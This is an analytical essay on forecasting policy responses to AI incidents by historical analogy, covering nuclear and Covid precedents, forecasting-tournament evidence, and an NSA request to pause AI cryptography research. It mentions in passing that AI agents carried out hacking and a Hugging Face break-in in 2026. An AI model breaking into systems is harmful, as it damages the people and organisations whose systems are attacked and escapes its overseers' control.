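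The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge said that the Hindenburg disaster of 1937, in which a German airship burned and 36 people died, "destroyed global interest in airships", and he saw a real risk of a similar moment for AI. But Britain had already given up on large airships after a crash in 1930 that killed 48, and aeroplanes were about to start carrying passengers across the Atlantic. Airships disappeared because aeroplanes were a better replacement, and AI has no such replacement, so an accident is more likely to bring new rules than to end its use.

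### How governments have responded so far

Governments had begun to respond before any disaster. President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government oversight of new models before release, which the WIRED podcast presents as part of the reaction to the agents' hacking. In September senators led by Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and a new federal agency. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible for AI, said his party was also working on legislation. *研究人员语出惊人，业内同僚加以论证，多位美国议员回应“AI失控”言论* (刘, 2026), a report in the state-owned Chinese newspaper Global Times, describes these reactions and adds that the White House regards slowing down as a threat in itself and resists regulation. The Sanders bill had not become law by early December.

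China's government has published an AI safety framework warning that AI may start to accelerate its own development, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Australia, where the affected portal was located, was preparing tighter rules by November.

This pattern fits the nuclear one, in which the countries directly affected did the most. It also points to a weakness in Hinton's second claim. He expected "world leaders other than Trump" to take notice, but most of the leading AI companies are American, and Trump's term runs until January 2029, more than a year after the forecast's deadline. A disaster could therefore alarm every government Hinton had in mind and still bring few binding limits on the companies that build the strongest models.

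Bhardwaj suggests that companies could regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did, because one company's recklessness puts pressure on the rest. The best example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities set up in 1979. Its inspectors visit each plant, compare it with the others and report to the chief executives. Utilities cooperated because another meltdown anywhere could have shut all of them down.

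That motive exists in AI, but other conditions are missing. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by sharing safety lessons, and they could pass the cost on to customers. They also had a government regulator that would step in if the institute failed. AI companies compete for the same customers and are secretive about their methods. The utilities also created their institute nine months after a meltdown, so the precedent gives little reason to expect an industry to act before an accident.

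### Covid-19 as a lesson for AI

In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, used the Covid pandemic to argue that, unless institutions improved, AI might not be much safer if its effects grew over years instead of arriving suddenly. Many people thought gradual change would be easier to manage because society could learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that Covid had offered all these advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Few countries had learned from SARS, many governments lost a month or more after the first warnings, and in March people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu.

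Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Covid and AI differed in important ways. Covid had given governments many new problems at once, which he did not expect AI to do. He also expected people to have more time to make decisions about AI. He added that developers can prevent an AI problem from ever arising, which is hardly possible with a pandemic.

The incidents of 2026 partly test these objections. Shah was right that the problem would be familiar, since, according to ChinaTalk, the Hugging Face break-in did not surprise people who work on AI safety. But their familiarity with the problem didn't prevent the break-in. Developers may be able to stop such problems before they start, but OpenAI took months to notice some of its own. Krakovna's analogy looks better than it did in 2020 as a warning about institutions that don't use the information they have.

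The Covid analogy is weaker as a general forecast that governments ignore warnings, because governments did not all react to Covid the same way. Taiwan and South Korea acted on early signs because, as described earlier, they had passed laws and trained staff after previous outbreaks. Similarly, governments that follow this year's minor AI incidents with permanent reporting duties and inspectors would be more likely to respond quickly next time.

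Covid also counts against the claim that a disaster is enough to bring international rules. It killed millions of people, but World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. Governments negotiated the Chernobyl treaties in five months, but those treaties covered much less.

### Can a poor match still be useful?

Researchers have also compared AI with nuclear technology as a whole, including weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and sorted them by the problem they address:

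- The early development of a powerful technology. These works study the years around the first atomic bomb, including physicists' attempts to keep research secret and the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials.
- International security. Some authors adapt the idea of deterrence. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", has rival powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt.
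- International institutions. Many authors ask whether AI needs its own version of the IAEA, and whether governments could track advanced chips the way they track uranium.
- Domestic safety rules. These authors look at licensing, liability, inspection and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

Critics say AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. A nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, which moves quickly and unpredictably, while governments controlled early nuclear work. Governments also do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

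Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy can still be useful in three ways. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry. It offers cautionary lessons about what failed, or about what worked for nuclear technology but would not work for AI. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered similar ones. She argues that none of these uses requires the close similarity that copying a policy would.

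This is a good defence of the research, but concepts and radical precedents only help forecasters list possible outcomes, not judge how likely each one is. They can even make those judgments worse, because a vivid scenario such as mutual sabotage comes to mind easily and may therefore seem more probable.

The cautionary lessons do imply forecasts, so similarity matters for them too. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. To predict that China would reject an AI treaty for the same reason, a forecaster must believe that China would see the treaty in the same way. The resemblance can be narrow, but it has to include the cause of the failure. Differences also matter most when they affect the cause of success or failure. Inspectors can check nuclear sites partly because uranium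 is a physical substance that is hard to hide. Software isn't physical, which is a reason to expect an IAEA for AI to struggle. AI's wider range of civilian uses makes it look very different from uranium, but that difference matters less to the forecast.

The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies had obtained many of its ideas. In 2022 he argued that AI laboratories could not keep a long lead through secrecy, even with equally strict security, and that rivals would stay close behind. Over the past two years, competitors have matched leading models within months, as he forecast. But they mostly did so through their own research and published work, and no laboratory has tried security as strict as the Manhattan Project's, so the outcome is weak evidence that leaks would erode a lead despite such security.

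Hatz's review can't show how often such lessons hold. She searched for works that explicitly used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so her 43 works leave out people who considered the comparison and dropped it. She also did not score the works' predictions. She notes that recent authors have moved from the 1940s to later periods of nuclear regulation as AI has advanced, and suggests that the most relevant precedent may change faster than researchers can study it.

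## Methods for using precedents in the first days after a shock

Officials and commentators often have to respond to a shock within days, before anyone has studied it. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course on the uses of history, wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for people in that position. They had found that officials tended to go straight to deciding what to do, relying on simple analogies and unexamined assumptions.

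### Neustadt and May's lists

Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, summarises their main steps:

1. List what is known about the situation, what is unclear and what people are presuming.
2. For each precedent that comes up, list its likenesses to the present and its differences from it.
3. Ask what new evidence would change each presumption.
4. Put odds on the outcome you expect.

The swine flu affair shows how the first and third steps work. In March 1976 officials knew that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers and that one had died. It was unclear whether the virus was spreading unseen outside Fort Dix. They presumed that it could be as deadly as the virus of 1918. Neustadt and May called their third step "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised the government that month. He asked what new evidence would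 persuade his colleagues not to vaccinate the whole country. If they had agreed on an answer, such as six months without a case anywhere else, officials would have had a reason to stop before the injections began in October.

May advised people to keep talking until they had at least three likenesses and three differences between the precedent and the current event. This is a useful check on laziness, but it is a weak test of a precedent because, in the earlier coin-flip example, an unrelated past event matches the target on at least three of ten features about 95% of the time.

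The list of differences is more useful, but people can write a good one and still go wrong. Bundy's list for Vietnam was careful, but it compared the start of America's war with the end of France's. In August 1956, Eden conceded that Nasser was no Hitler because he had no warlike people behind him, but by September Eden was making the comparison anyway.

Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade but took seriously one between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. That comparison helped turn Kennedy against the strike. Neustadt and May picked this single case knowing that it had ended well, and it took place 24 years before they published their steps. The Pearl Harbor comparison was also mainly a moral objection, so it is weak evidence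 about forecasting. Donato himself warns against crediting the use of history with ending the crisis.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the lists make forecasts more accurate. The closest evidence comes from tournaments designed mainly to test other methods.

### Reference classes in practice

In reference class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a class of past cases by a stated rule, finds out how often each outcome occurred, and adjusts for anything unusual about the new case. Kahneman's colleague did all of this from memory when he recalled other curriculum teams and then rated his own lower.

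Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, give an example from a 2019 tournament. Forecasters had to say whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September. One reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017.

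Laplace's rule can turn the second remark into a probability. By June 2019 North Korea had gone five full periods of that length without such a launch, so the rule gives a chance of 1/(5 + 2), or about 14%. A reference class that began in 2016 would have included two years of frequent testing and given a much higher figure, which is the reference class problem again. North Korea fired only shorter-range missiles that summer, then tested a medium-range one on 2 October, two days after the question closed.

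#### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on teaching people to use reference classes comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It competed in four tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year volunteers gave probabilities for a selection of 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

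The project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from a reference class, average independent estimates, adjust to new evidence in proportion to its strength, and watch for common biases. The table compares the Brier scores of people who worked alone.

| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement with training |
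|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

An hour's teaching produced gains in each of the four years, which is a strong result by the standards of this field. The figures exclude anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, so they cover only people who were willing to keep forecasting for months.

The experiment tested the whole course, of which reference classes were only one part. In the first year, the project also gave 113 people a different course, which taught them to challenge assumptions, identify the main causes and think through the best and worst cases. This course did not include reference classes, yet the people who took it did 11% better than the untrained group. The result gives some support to Neustadt and May's method, which also has people question their presumptions, and weakens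 the case that reference classes explain the gains.

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick boxes for which of the course's ten principles they had used. When the researchers analysed all ten together, only the use of reference classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. The principles about politics, such as working out who holds power, showed no such benefit. But people are poor judges of how they reached a conclusion, so the ticked boxes are weak evidence of which principles the forecasters used.

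#### What forecasters write

Karvetski and colleagues studied forecasters' written explanations. They trained a program to estimate how likely an explanation was to use a reference class, based on words such as "last", "average" and "between". They then compared each forecaster's average estimate with that person's accuracy, using only the first explanation the forecaster gave for each question.

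| | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project, 2011–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 485 | 1,948, counting each person once per year |
| Explanations | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of accuracy with use of reference classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of accuracy with weighing opposing considerations | 0.20 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.18 means that the use of reference classes accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and a correlation of 0.32 means it accounts for about 10%. In the project's fourth year, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.15 for the ticked boxes, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of the text.

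These correlations don't show that reference classes caused the better forecasts, since careful people may both look up past cases and forecast well for other reasons. Longer explanations also tended to score higher on every measure of reasoning, although reference classes predicted accuracy better than length did. After adjusting for length, training raised the program's score for reference classes by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so training may have worked mostly in other ways. Working in a team improved accuracy about twice as much as training did, and a forecaster can find colleagues on the first day after a shock.

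Forecasters who wrote down opposing arguments and took them seriously did about as well as those who used reference classes. Listing the differences between a precedent and the current event is one way to make forecasters consider such arguments.

Tournament questions were easier than the ones a shock raises because each had a list of possible answers and a closing date. The 2019 questions stayed open for 97 days on average. Murmann and Beisemann point out that the usual tournament score averages a forecaster's errors over the days a question is open, so a forecaster who was right early and wrong late can score the same as one who was wrong early and right late. After a shock, being right in the first week may matter most.

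### Language models as precedent finders

Human memory is least reliable at the step of finding precedents, and a language model can suggest dozens in minutes. Its suggestions don't depend on which war the user lived through. A user could also leave names, countries and technologies out of the description, as Green and Armstrong did when they disguised the conflicts they studied, so that the model has only causes and relations to match.

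No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for forecasts based on precedents that a language model found. In the nearest results, telling the 2024 models described earlier to reason by analogy barely changed their scores, and the tests of Event Signature Transfer gave no general success rate.

Researchers have made more progress on combining models' forecasts with those from other sources. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports gains in accuracy from estimating where a model adds something to the forecasts people already have. It includes the caveat that a source's past record doesn't guarantee its future reliability, a particular worry after a shock, when conditions may have just changed.

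The same paper warns of contaminated information, which makes it hard to test how well models find precedents. Any model trained on ordinary text has already been trained on accounts of how Suez and swine flu ended, so it can pick the precedent that fits the ending. A fair test needs shocks that happened after the model's training data end, and there are few of those for each new model. Models may also suggest the same famous cases that newspapers do, because newspapers are part of their training data. Until someone measures this, a model's suggestions are best treated as cases to look up.

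### What each method costs

Kennedy had six days between seeing the photographs of the missiles in Cuba and announcing a blockade, which is more time than most people have before they comment on a shock.

| Method | Time after the shock | What holds it up | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neustadt and May's lists | Probably an hour or two for a small group | Missing facts about the new event | No direct test |
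| Reference class | Minutes from memory, days for a proper count | Nobody has listed the past cases | Training that included it improved scores by 6% to 12% |
| Structured analogies | About half an hour per expert | Finding five willing experts | Right 46% of the time, against 32% for unaided experts, in eight conflicts |
| Language model search | Minutes, then hours of checking | Invented or misremembered details | None for finding precedents |

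Recruiting experts is the main difficulty with structured analogies, since very few of the people Green and Armstrong contacted took part. An organisation that expects shocks could recruit its experts, run training and compile lists of past cases beforehand. The training and lists take an hour or a few days in a quiet month but are hard to arrange during a crisis.

Spending more time on forecasts seems to help. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and found that people who deliberated longer and updated more often were more accurate. But few tournament forecasts get much time, and *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that spending ten hours on a question is hard when a tournament has 30 or more. The trained volunteers in the fourth year spent 3.7 hours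 a week on all their questions together, slightly less than the untrained ones, so their gains from training took no extra time.

On the first day, a forecaster can estimate a rough base rate and list a few ways the event differs from its precedents. The forecaster can replace that estimate once someone has counted the cases properly. Mellers and colleagues' result suggests that revising often is a good habit in itself.

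### A live case: the pause in cryptography research

The comparison below is an original illustration based on information public on 7 December 2026. Its forecasts are untested, and its odds are judgements.

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Forecasters can use Neustadt and May's first step to sort the rest of the news.

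We know that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the government. In a joint statement, the companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. They are withholding their methods and have not announced a pause.

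**Unclear.** Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, could not tell whether all three had. The NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first, but Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The severity of the threat is also in doubt. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) contrasts two official notices of 2 December, one reporting no immediate and widespread threat and one, from the NSA alone, calling the discoveries a significant threat.

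The request makes sense only if one presumes that secrecy will keep rivals from finding the same weaknesses for long enough to matter. There is already reason to doubt this, because two companies found weaknesses separately and one of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

#### Three candidate precedents

Reuters compared the proposed rules to the US government's failed attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption. Three other cases involve research instead of products.

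The first precedent began in July 1977, when an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export rules. Researchers presented their work anyway. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications and lifted both the same year. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication.

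In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their request led to a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, where about 150 people agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them.

The bird-flu dispute concerned two studies in which scientists made the virus spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. In January 2012 the researchers announced a pause in such work that was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

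| Precedent | Likenesses | Differences | Forecast implied | Date to score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s cryptography dispute | Same agency, same subject, and mathematics that others can rediscover | Those researchers wanted to publish, while the companies are withholding their methods; three companies are easier to press than scattered academics | No law or regulation in force requires a clearance or NSA approval for this research | 31 December 2027 |
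| Asilomar, 1975 | Researchers stopped before any known harm | The scientists called that pause themselves and debated it with journalists present; containment made their experiments safer, but a published attack can't be contained | At least one of the three companies announces that it has resumed, under published safeguards | 31 July 2027 |
| Bird-flu papers, 2011–12 | The results already exist, the danger lies in the details, and a government body asked for silence | Health officials could use the details to watch for dangerous mutations; defenders can replace weak encryption without them | Anthropic or OpenAI publishes its method in full | 30 June 2027 |

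The Asilomar case took seven months and the bird-flu case took six, so their dates are set that long after the newspaper report, then moved to the end of the month. The 1970s dispute took more than three years to reach its voluntary system, so its date is used only to check whether compulsion has arrived. A forecast that a company will announce or publish something counts as wrong if the company stays silent.

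Some differences matter more than others. Bird flu looks like the closest match because it was also about whether to publish dangerous details, but the argument that defenders needed those details is much weaker for encryption, which lowers the chance of full publication by the end of June to perhaps 10%. The Asilomar forecast requires openness from companies and an agency that have dealt with each other in secret since the summer, so 25% seems high. The 1970s forecast is the most likely to come true, at about 75%, because Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when", and an agency that already gets cooperation has less need for a law.

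#### A precedent that the candidates miss

People remember all three cases partly because they ended mostly in public. Research that stays secret leaves no public dispute to recall. Searching for cases in which a company found a way to attack encryption and the NSA wanted it kept secret turns up a better match.

A forecaster who searches for "research pauses" will not find the case of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers, because nobody paused any research in public. IBM researchers working on what became the US Data Encryption Standard knew of the attack in 1974, and the company kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. The Israeli academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it in 1990, and an IBM designer confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

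The IBM precedent implies that Anthropic and OpenAI will still not have published their methods on 31 December 2027, and that any method published by then will have been found by someone else. The main difference is speed, since IBM's secret lasted about 16 years and today's companies have rivals with similar tools. Cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If a university or a foreign laboratory publishes a comparable attack, that would answer Alexander's question for this case. The presumption behind the pause would have failed, and the American companies should become much more likely to resume and publish.
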